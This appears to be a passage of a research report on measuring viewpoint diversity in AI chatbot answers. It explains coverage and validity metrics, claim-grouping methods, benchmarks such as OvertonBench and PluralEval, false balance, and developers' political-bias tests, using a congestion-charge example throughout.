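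The label "neutral" is a particular problem for measuring viewpoint range because, as Draws and colleagues noted in 2020, a neutral document may have no opinion, give a balanced overview or be irrelevant. On a stance scale, an answer that explains all five views of the congestion charge could score 0, the same as one that only explains how drivers pay it.

### Replacing the list and the reading history

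Researchers can also apply most of these formulas to a single written answer if they can find an equivalent for each input.

| Measure | Instead of the articles in the list | Instead of the history, pool or other lists |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The answer's topics and reading level | The user's earlier messages or stored profile; without either, only the wording of the question |
| Fragmentation | The viewpoints in one user's answer | The viewpoints in other users' answers to the same question |
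| Activation | The strength of emotion in each sentence | The same score for the pages the answer cites, or for a set of human texts |
| Representation | Claims or passages, each assigned to a viewpoint | A reference set with a target share for each viewpoint |
| Alternative voices | The people and groups whose views the answer reports | The people and groups in the cited pages or the wider debate |
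| nDD and nDJS | Viewpoints in the first sentence, the first two, and so on | Viewpoints in the whole answer |
| nDVB | Claims labelled with a stance and a reason | The same ideal of equal shares |

As with α-nDCG, the rank weights would need evidence of how people read answers.

Measurements of fragmentation need the same correction for noise as those in the 2012 study of Google. In September 2025, for *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" and repeated them five minutes later. Up to 27% of the responses changed.

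Representation is the easiest measure to transfer, but its result depends heavily on the categories the researcher chooses. An answer might say "supporters point to cleaner air, while critics worry about the cost to poorer drivers", with equal space for each side. Its distance from the target is 0, a perfect score, if the researcher counts stances and the target is half for and half against, but 0.63, nearly as bad as list 2, if the researcher counts viewpoints and the target is equal shares for all five.

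## How are the viewpoints in a written answer found, and against what range are they counted?

Before calculating any such score, a researcher has to decide which viewpoints the answer contains and which ones it could have contained. There are several methods for each decision, and all of them make errors. Suppose that the resident who asks about the congestion charge gets this answer:

> A congestion charge would cut traffic and clean up the air in the centre. Cities that introduced one now have fewer cars, faster buses and lower pollution. Many residents would accept it only if the money went to public transport. Some critics worry that it might be hard on poorer drivers.

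A careful reader would find viewpoints A (it cuts traffic and pollution), B (yes, if the money funds public transport) and C (it burdens poorer drivers). D (it hurts shops) and E (close streets to through traffic instead) are missing, so viewpoint coverage is 3/5, or 60%.

### Five ways to turn text into countable views

The quickest method is to label the stance of each sentence or of the whole answer. This answer would probably count as "for". Stance labels can't separate A from B, or C from D.

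Models can also misjudge a passage that concedes a point to the other side. In one task from *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models had to decide whether a passage that mixed several arguments leaned for or against a proposition. GPT-4o did best, with 76% correct, compared with 86% for people. Every model failed on the same 34 passages, and 20 of those conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. For example, "While a charge may burden poorer drivers, it is the best way to clear the streets" supports the charge, but a model may label it as opposed because of its first half.

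A finer method is to split the text into claims and group the claims that mean the same thing. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this for 70 million claims in three steps.

1. A language model splits the text into separate claims, three sentences at a time. The answer above contains about seven: the charge would cut traffic, it would clean the air, other cities have fewer cars, they have faster buses, they have lower pollution, many residents set a condition, and some critics worry about poorer drivers.
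2. A smaller model checks whether two claims entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. "The charge would reduce traffic" and "Traffic would fall because of the charge" pass this test.
3. A claim joins an existing group if it and at least one member entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new group.

The seven claims would probably stay in seven groups, because a prediction that traffic will fall and a report that it fell elsewhere don't entail each other. But five of the seven support A. The method therefore measures how much different information a text contains, which is what Wright and colleagues wanted to know, and not how many viewpoints. They acknowledge that it separates claims that partly overlap. It can also make the opposite error. Because a claim has to match only one member of a group, a chain of small differences can connect claims that no longer mean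 the same thing. (Wright and colleagues used another algorithm to break up groups of more than 100 claims.)

Judging how much two arguments overlap comes closer to measuring viewpoints. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same debate questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments. It then labelled pairs of arguments as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and the researchers usually counted the first two labels as a match. "Charging drivers would clear the streets" and "A fee would reduce congestion and fumes" could therefore match, although neither entails the other.

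These labels don't always produce clearly separate groups. When the judge labeled argument X equivalent to Y and Y equivalent to Z, it labeled X equivalent to Z only 67.3% of the time. An argument such as "a charge would cut traffic and pay for better buses" overlaps with both A and B and could merge them into one group. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, and a thousand arguments require 499,500. Extracting one main argument suits an opinion essay better than an answer that reports several views, so a researcher would have to split such an answer into viewpoints first.

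Another approach is to group people instead of texts. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to write their own opinion on a question and then vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group stood for a viewpoint. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answer represented their perspective. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4.

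With this method, nobody has to find the viewpoints in the answer, and no language model decides which opinions are the same. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider this fairer to participants and less likely to introduce a model's biases. But votes don't show why people agree. Residents who hold C and those who hold D may all agree that the charge is unfair to poorer drivers and bad for shops. They would then vote almost identically and be grouped together, even though their main reasons differ.

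Grouping claims by the distance between their embeddings takes the least computation, but it can put opposites together. Wright and colleagues compared "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" with its negation and got a similarity of 0.94. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" gave a lower similarity, 0.805. Grouping their own claims by embeddings instead of entailment merged too many of them and lowered the groups' average cohesion from 4.17 to 3.48, as rated by an LLM judge on a scale of 1 to 5. Entailment had separated too many claims, since 13.8% of those it left ungrouped belonged in a group, compared with 0.4% for embeddings.

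Yao grouped extracted opinions using embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.65. Human annotators checked 398 extractions and found 98.2% correct. The ranking of the tested prompting conditions was nearly the same with two other embedding models, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. These checks support the extraction and the rankings, but they don't show that the opinions in a group share a viewpoint. Yao's extraction step also discarded factual statements. For the congestion charge, that would remove the sentence about other cities, which is the main evidence for A.

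### How reliable are the labels?

Wright and colleagues checked the labels for claims, and Kim and colleagues checked those for arguments and stances. In the table, r is a correlation and κ (kappa) is agreement beyond chance, so the two aren't directly comparable.

| What the raters judged | Agreement between two people | Agreement between LLM judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Claims: is the claim faithful to the text? | r = 0.74 | r = 0.60 |
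| Claims: how many did the extraction miss? | r = 0.58 | r = 0.68 |
| Claims: does each group have something in common? | r = 0.44 | r = 0.68 |
| Main arguments: overlap, four labels | κ = 0.61 | κ = 0.58 and 0.50 |
| Main arguments: match or no match | κ = 0.80 | κ = 0.86 with each person |
| Essays: stance, five labels | – | κ = 0.625 |

People agreed least about whether the claims in a group belonged together, the judgement that matters most for counting views. The judge's higher figure there is less impressive than it looks, because it measures agreement with labels that the annotators had settled by discussion, with a third person breaking ties. Agreement on arguments was much higher when people only had to decide whether two of them matched, so a count based on matches is more reliable than one based on finer degrees of overlap. The samples were small, with 100 items for most rows and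 20 essays for stance.

Language models also tend to count too many viewpoints. Nie and colleagues took 762 opinions from Kialo, a website that organises debates into pros and cons, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one five times in the style of Reddit comments. They joined several rewrites into each passage and asked 12 models how many distinct opinions it contained. The best model was right 36% of the time and GPT-4o 29%. All 12 models got the same 47 passages wrong, and 71.5% of their answers to those passages were too high. One passage about schools had eight parts but only four opinions, and four of the parts made the same point about conformity and mental health.

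People were right only 44% of the time, and on average their counts were about as far off as GPT-4o-mini's (1.01 against 0.94), so the task itself is probably ambiguous. On Kialo, "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" are separate arguments, but one comment can easily make both. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be better at recognising paraphrases, but that can't settle which arguments should count as separate opinions.

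A list of opinions makes the task much easier. Given a single rewritten argument and a list of the opinions it might have come from, people picked the right opinion 90.6% of the time. The best model was right 85.4% of the time, and GPT-4o 74.8%. Most models confused opinions on the same side more often than opinions on different sides. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap in accuracy between them suggests that checking an answer against a known list of viewpoints is more reliable than asking a model to count them from scratch.

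### Presence and prominence

Viewpoint coverage gives an answer the same credit for half a page on a viewpoint as for one hedged clause. To measure prominence, a researcher could use three substitutes for rank:

- the share of the answer's words that express the viewpoint
- the place where the viewpoint first appears
- the share of its claims that the answer hedges ("might") or attributes to someone else ("critics worry")

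| Viewpoint | Share of words | First appears in | Claims hedged or attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | Sentence 1 | 0 of 5 |
| B | 25% | Sentence 3 | 1 of 1 |
| C | 22% | Sentence 4 | 1 of 1 |

The answer includes all three viewpoints, but it states A as fact and presents C as something some people worry about. The effective number of viewpoints, calculated from word shares, is 2.76. The maximum is 3, so word share alone would miss most of this difference in treatment.

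Each substitute can mislead. B may need more words than A because it includes a condition. Order, like rank weights, matters only if readers pay less attention as they read on. A hedge may be accurate, for example if studies disagree about the effect on poorer drivers, so it suggests unequal treatment only if the answer states equally uncertain claims for A without one. Until someone measures how each feature affects readers, it's better to report the three separately than to combine them in one score.

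A researcher also has to record prominence before extracting opinions. Yao's extraction step removes hedging on purpose, so "some critics worry that it might be hard on poorer drivers" would become something like "The charge is hard on poorer drivers". Removing the hedging makes opinions easier to compare but hides how the answer presented them.

The ratings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected probably reflect prominence to some extent, since someone who holds viewpoint C could give this answer a 2. But a low rating doesn't show whether the viewpoint was missing, covered too briefly or hedged too heavily.

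### Where the reference set comes from

Reference sets usually come from surveys, crowd discussions, published essays or web pages, and each source leaves out different people.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues surveyed 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of the 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. If 1% of the public hold a view, there is a 55% chance that nobody in a random sample of 60 holds it. Even if one respondent does hold it, one person may not form a group. Surveys like this one also miss people in other countries and those who don't take paid online surveys.

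Crowd discussions contain views that people volunteered without a researcher asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) splits crowd responses into non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. This method misses the views of people who read but never post. The layout of a debate site also matters, since Kialo's division into pros and cons would suit C and D but has no obvious place for E, which proposes a different measure.

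Published essays usually contain better-developed arguments from fewer people. Kim and colleagues used 1,039 essays from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and 448 from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. The newspaper debates had about five essays each, all by people an editor invited. For a debate about the congestion charge, an editor might well invite an economist and a mayor, but probably not a driver who can't afford the charge.

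Web pages are the natural baseline for AI search. For each topic, Wright and colleagues took up to 40 Google results from a search in the US region on 1 January 2026. Pages in other languages or with low rankings are likely to be missing. The baseline may also become less useful as more web pages contain AI-written text, because researchers will increasingly be comparing AI answers with other AI answers.

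*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs directly with individual human responses, which avoids having to define a list of viewpoints in advance. But if a researcher averaged the matches over all respondents, a view that half of them held would count for half the score, so the method would weight views by popularity even if no one had chosen to do so.

A coverage score also needs a human comparison, because no single person would mention every view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares model outputs with equally large samples of human-written book reviews that were not used to build the reference set. If five residents' comments on the charge together typically covered three of the five viewpoints, five chatbot answers that together covered three would not be unusually narrow.

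### Why coverage needs a second score

An answer can cover every viewpoint in the reference set and also contain views that nobody holds. In a survey of research on pluralism in language models, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with validity. If H is the set of viewpoints that people support and M is the set in the model's answer,

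coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Here |M ∩ H| is the number of viewpoints in both sets. Coverage is the same as subtopic recall, and validity is what search researchers would call precision. Suppose a second answer lists all five viewpoints on the congestion charge and adds five invented ones, for example that the charge should apply only to red cars.

| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
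|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
| A to E and five invented views | 5/5 = 100% | 5/10 = 50% |

By coverage alone, the second answer is better. Adding a view can never lower an answer's coverage, because |H| stays the same and |M ∩ H| cannot shrink. A developer who trained a model to maximise coverage could therefore end up with one that writes long lists of doubtful opinions. This is a practical concern, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to present a wider range of views and tested with a score based on coverage.

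Paraphrases can inflate validity. If an answer states view A in three different ways and adds one invented view, its validity should be 1/2, but a judge that counts each paraphrase as a separate view would put it at 3/4. Researchers therefore have to remove duplicates first, a step at which the models in *PERSPECTRA* often failed.

Validity also depends on how complete the reference set is. When Kim and colleagues asked five models from 2026 for deliberately diverse essays on the newspaper debates, 40% to 52% of each model's main arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one model argued that high standards of hygiene get in the way of human connection. None of the nine human writers made that argument, but many people might agree with it. Low validity can therefore mean either that the model invented views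 or that the reference set is too small. Asking more people about the unmatched views would help show which is true.

### Equal weight, popularity or evidence?

The coverage formula gives every viewpoint the same weight. To see how much this matters, suppose again that public support for A to E is 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

| Answer contains | Coverage with equal weights | Coverage weighted by popularity |
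|---|---|---|
| A and C | 40% | 60% |
| B, D and E | 60% | 40% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report scores with viewpoints weighted equally and with viewpoints weighted by popularity. One of their questions, on gun control, had six viewpoints. About 61% of participants supported stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score 33% with equal weights and about 66% with popularity weights.

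The case for equal weights is that readers most need to hear the views they wouldn't otherwise meet, which are often the rare ones. Equal weights also require no estimate of public support. Their main weakness is that the result depends on how the researcher divides the debate. If the researcher splits A into "it cuts traffic" and "it cuts pollution", the coverage of the answer with A, B and C rises from 3/5 to 4/6, although neither the answer nor public opinion has changed. Wu and Bodhwani warn of the same problem in systems that combine the outputs of several models with equal weights.

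Weighting by popularity avoids this, because the two halves of A still add up to 40%. Leaving out a very rare view also lowers the score only slightly. But a chatbot could then score well by repeating what most people already think, and the right weights would differ from one country to another.

Weighting by evidence would give more credit for well-supported views. This makes sense for the factual parts of a viewpoint. Studies of other cities can show whether shops lost trade, which bears directly on D. They can't show how much of a burden on poorer drivers is acceptable, so they can only partly settle C. Someone also has to assess the evidence, and that person may be biased or wrong.

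### False balance on settled questions

Evidence matters most for questions that science has largely settled. Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, and 20% of the public believe they do. One answer explains that large studies have found no link, while another gives both opinions equal space and leaves the reader to decide.

| Score | "Studies have found no link" | Both opinions, as equals |
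|---|---|---|
| Coverage, equal weights | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage, weighted by popularity | 80% | 100% |
| Coverage, refuted view removed from the reference set | 100% | 100% |
| Validity, refuted view removed from the reference set | 100% | 50% |

The misleading answer scores higher under both equal and popularity weights. The accurate answer scores higher only when views are weighted by validity and the refuted view is left out of the reference set. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call this problem "both-sidesism" in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* and warn that it can mislead people about how credible a view is.

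The usual definition of Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to include all reasonable views, doesn't solve the problem. In the version Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote, a view is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A refuted belief can therefore count as reasonable if enough people hold it.

Leaving the belief out may not help the reader either, since many people ask the question because they have heard the claim. A better answer would mention that some parents believe vaccines cause autism and explain why the evidence is against it. To credit such an answer, a researcher can record how it treats each view (as correct, as one side of an open dispute, or as mistaken) and check whether that treatment fits the evidence. It also helps to separate questions of fact, such as whether vaccines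 cause autism, from questions that are partly about values, such as whether vaccination should be compulsory. A wide range of views on compulsory vaccination is reasonable.

People dispute some factual questions, such as which country a territory belongs to, because they recognise different authorities. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* collects 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database, and reports that none of the four models tested reliably acknowledged the disputes. So a rule that every factual question should get a single answer would make some answers too narrow.

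### Can an answer be neutral instead?

If, as Fisher and colleagues argue, full political neutrality is impossible, developers cannot avoid choosing weights by making the system neutral.

- Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, so it already favours some views over others.
- There is no neutral midpoint, because a moderate position is also a position. "Try the charge for a year" is a policy that some residents would oppose.
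- Saying nothing tends to help the stronger side. If the city has no charge, that may be the side that wants to keep things as they are.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.
- Training data and human feedback contain biases. Because models also choose words partly at random, a system that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer.

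These arguments aren't equally strong. Because answers vary randomly, they can't all be perfectly neutral, but researchers can still measure the average over many answers. They can also count the viewpoints in a text without knowing the developer's intentions. The arguments about midpoints and silence are harder to dismiss because they apply to anything the system might say or decline to say.

Fisher and colleagues accept the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. For the congestion charge, these might look as follows.

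| Approximation | What might happen | Range of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | None |
| Avoidance | It explains how drivers pay but not whether the charge is a good idea | None |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents A to E | All five in one answer |
| Output transparency | It argues for A and says that the answer favours the charge | One, with a warning |
| Uniform neutrality | Drivers and cyclists get much the same answer | Could be narrow for everyone |
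| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their leaning | A filter bubble |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's overall leaning | Any |
| Neutrality through diversity | Competing chatbots favour different viewpoints | Wide across the market, possibly narrow for each user |

Only reasonable pluralism aims for high viewpoint coverage within a single answer. Fisher and colleagues say its drawbacks are long answers that may overwhelm the reader, disputes over which views are reasonable, and the risk of false balance. They suggest choosing an approximation to suit the question, so a chatbot might present all five viewpoints on the congestion charge but avoid a question for which it can't give a balanced overview.

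Neutrality and viewpoint coverage can also differ in practice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored seven models on 15 political questions and compared the scores with another study's ratings of how politically slanted people found the same models. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral (r = −0.41), but with only seven models this could easily be due to chance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead measures neutrality by how much groups with opposing positions approve of an answer. Supporters and opponents of the congestion charge might approve equally of an answer that contains only A and C.

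## How much of the range of human views does one answer cover?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested eight models that were current in spring 2025 and found that a single answer covered about 39% of the viewpoints on a question. In their benchmark, OvertonBench, a viewpoint counts as covered if the Americans who hold it rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, where 4 means "mostly represented". Each participant rated all eight models' answers to three questions, which produced 28,992 ratings in total.

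A model's OvertonScore is its average viewpoint coverage across all 60 questions. Fifteen were about US politics, such as gun control and the death penalty, and the other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft. The scores below are statistically adjusted for each question's difficulty.

| Model | All 60 questions | Politics | Values and everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
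| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The overall ranking of models means little, because only Gemma differed significantly from the average. The kind of question mattered more. DeepSeek V3 scored highest on values and lowest on politics, while o4-mini scored highest on politics and second lowest on values.

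An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would score 0.169, and a typical answer scored a little more than twice that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it. The pooled score was 0.687, so someone who read all eight answers would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints.

Weighting viewpoints by popularity raises the average score to 0.48. But an answer that represented only the largest group on each question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that (0.530). The models often failed to satisfy people with the most common view, which is odd if the problem is that they repeat what most people think.

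### Feeling represented is not the same as being mentioned

On the gun control question, o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, apparently the call for stricter laws and the mixed position. The other seven models covered none.

The seven models probably included the case for stricter laws among several arguments about gun control, and nobody felt mostly represented. In the congestion charge example, a resident who holds A might give "supporters say A, critics say C" a 3, because half of it argues against the charge, and give a 5 to an answer that argues only for A. If people rate answers this way, the score partly rewards taking sides. On climate policy, o4-mini covered only one of four viewpoints, but 80% of participants held it.

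Small groups cause a different problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of the nine viewpoints on the death penalty, but only two of the roughly 60 participants (3.3%) held them. Each viewpoint therefore belonged to one person, and a single rating of 4 was enough to cover it. A large group has to reach an average of 4. If seven of its ten members give a 4 and three give a 2, the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as missing, even though most members felt mostly represented. The paper's formal definition requires only a majority, so the average is a stricter test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that noisier ratings in large groups may be why so few models beat the 0.524 baseline, but larger groups gave slightly higher ratings on average (r = 0.25).

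The groups also overlapped. Of the statements they voted on, participants agreed with 85% of those from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some gap was inevitable because Poole-Dayan and colleagues had used the same votes to form the groups, but they treat it as strong evidence that the groups represent distinct viewpoints.

The threshold of 4 is also a choice. When the researchers tried lower thresholds, down to 3.6, the top three models stayed the same. The rest of the order was less stable, with a typical rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.64 on the full set of questions. For eight models, that means about five of the 28 pairs changed places. A lower threshold can only raise the unadjusted scores, so 0.39 depends on how strict a threshold the researchers chose.

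A perfect score may also be out of reach, since people who want stricter gun laws and people who want none would both have to feel mostly represented by the same text. The study didn't test human-written answers, so it doesn't show how well a good writer could score or whether the models' answers were narrower than a person's. It is good evidence that many Americans did not see their own view well represented in answers from these eight models, but weaker evidence that the answers left those views out.

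### A language model as a substitute for the raters

Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. They gave Gemini a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of seven models' answers, and had it predict the rating of the eighth. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the other seven ratings.

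The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, but this overstates the agreement. They replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time with predicted ones and kept those of the other seven, so most of each ranking was bound to match. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. The correlation is this low mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place in the human ranking to first in the predicted one. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

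The judge also scored three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. The judge had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. None of the three shows a clear improvement on o4-mini, though they are also from 2025. The website of Poole-Dayan and colleagues still gives eight as the number of models assessed.

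### Counting views from Reddit discussions

PluralEval, the framework that Mundada and colleagues presented in July 2026, measures whether a view appears in the text, not whether anyone feels represented. Its reference sets come from WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 Reddit threads, including discussions from AskPolitics, AskEconomics and AITA, a forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

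The researchers split the comments into single opinions, group similar opinions within each thread, and summarise each group. Each summary is one viewpoint in the reference set, with a popularity score from the votes on the original comments. An LLM judge then checks which summaries a model's output entails.

The main finding on coverage is that it falls when a user reveals a belief. Another test measured whether models can identify which views are popular. When the user had stated no belief, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two views from AITA 77.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

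A peer reviewer of the paper by Mundada and colleagues pointed out that the coverage test pools several answers to the same prompt, while a user normally gets one. If four answers on the congestion charge contain views A and B, A and C, A and D, and A and E, their pooled coverage is 100%, but each reader sees only 40% of the views. For that test, the researchers also kept only threads with enough contradictory views, so the results apply to unusually contested discussions.

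The judge probably overestimates coverage. It agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs, and most of its errors were lenient, accepting an opinion that was on the same topic but slightly different. For example, it might count "The charge would cost some people money" as C (it burdens poorer drivers). Mundada and colleagues reply that comparisons between models still hold because the leniency affects every model, but this is true only if the models are equally vague. A model that writes in generalities would gain more from a lenient judge.

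Another reviewer asked whether people would see the higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The researchers had not tested this, and replied that raters would first need to know all the views in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids that difficulty because each participant judges only how well an answer represents their own view. The two methods therefore have opposite weaknesses. A study that applied both to the same answers would show how often people feel unrepresented by an answer that mentions their view.

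Scores from OvertonBench and WildSCOPE aren't comparable, because their reference sets come from different people. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating which population's views each such benchmark contains. The views in OvertonBench come from English-speaking Americans who take paid surveys, and those in WildSCOPE come from people who comment on three forums on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male.

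### An answer can be in the middle and still be narrow

Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 36% of the time. The neutrality scores came from a study that Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. More than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

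If the relationship is real, one possible reason, suggested by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, is that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. Another is that people feel represented by answers that take their side, which other people then see as slanted.

Asking a model to be neutral can widen the range of views in its answer. In the slant study, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments from both sides.

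In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) treat a model's central position and the range of its output as separate properties. They consider the negative correlation proof that the two are separate, which is too much to conclude from seven models. But the distinction doesn't depend on the correlation. Suppose a researcher collects ten texts on the congestion charge and scores each from +2 (gives only the case for it) to −2 (only the case against), with 0 for a neutral or balanced text.

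| The ten texts | Average position | Viewpoints in each text | Viewpoints in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All explain only how drivers pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five argue only for A, five only for C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All say "supporters say A, critics say C" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All give A to E a fair hearing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All favour the charge but explain A to E | +1 | 5 | 5 |

An average of 0 shows that the texts don't lean one way overall, but they may present anywhere from zero to five viewpoints. The texts in the last row lean towards the charge, but they cover more of the debate than most of the neutral texts do.

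This affects how to interpret a large study of the Swedish election in September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each prompt had neutral, positive and negative versions. Between 30 July and 12 August, they sent all the prompts to six models and collected 148,302 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the stance of each text on a five-point scale like the one above.

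In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, said that the models often ended up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape". The exception was Grok, which took more conservative positions on migration, crime and gender.

The evidence for the middle position is the distance between each model's average score and the positions of Sweden's eight parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scale also limits what these distances can show. The parties' positions were coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no 0, so a model that wrote only neutral text would be one or two points from every party on every issue. It would seem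 closest to the party with the most positions coded −1 or 1, regardless of which side the party took. The actual distances, averaged over the issues, ranged from 1.45 to 1.92.

Averages near 0 can also hide strong disagreement between texts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok's average was −0.46. It wrote 12 texts mostly or entirely in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 mostly or entirely against, and it refused three times. A user could have got any of these results, depending on the writing task.

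The labels are more informative about range than the averages are, because a text labeled "only pro" mentions no opposing argument. The table gives the number of issues on which at least half of a model's responses to the neutral prompts had the same label.

| Model | Supporting side only | Neutral or balanced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 of 107 issues | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 |
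| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 |

On 38 issues, at least half of DeepSeek's texts gave only one side, although it is one of the five models that supposedly kept to the middle ground. These texts could still average out across issues because some proposals were left-wing and others right-wing.

The prompts may have caused some of this one-sidedness. One of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support for adoption rather than a range of views. The labels also need checking, since the researchers had not finished comparing them with human judgements.

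When prompted to support the proposal, the models did so in 83% to 93% of texts on average, and when prompted to oppose it, they did so in 97% to 99%. So users can get the opposing case from all six models if they know to ask for it.

### What the developers' own tests count

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. One part of each test concerns whether answers include other views.

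OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
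- asymmetric coverage, which means stressing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

Of the kinds of bias OpenAI tested for, asymmetric coverage is the closest to viewpoint coverage, and it was one of the three most common. The highest overall bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics, so this is a poor measure of bias on contested questions. The test excluded web search, so it doesn't measure the loss of views when a model chooses sources.

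The test's public description mentions model answers for the grader to compare with, but no list of viewpoints for each topic. The grader therefore has to identify missing viewpoints without a list, and could easily pass an answer that gives only one argument for each side.

Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposite sides. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, one pair consists of a prompt to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens healthcare. The test measures whether the two responses are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the model refuses. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

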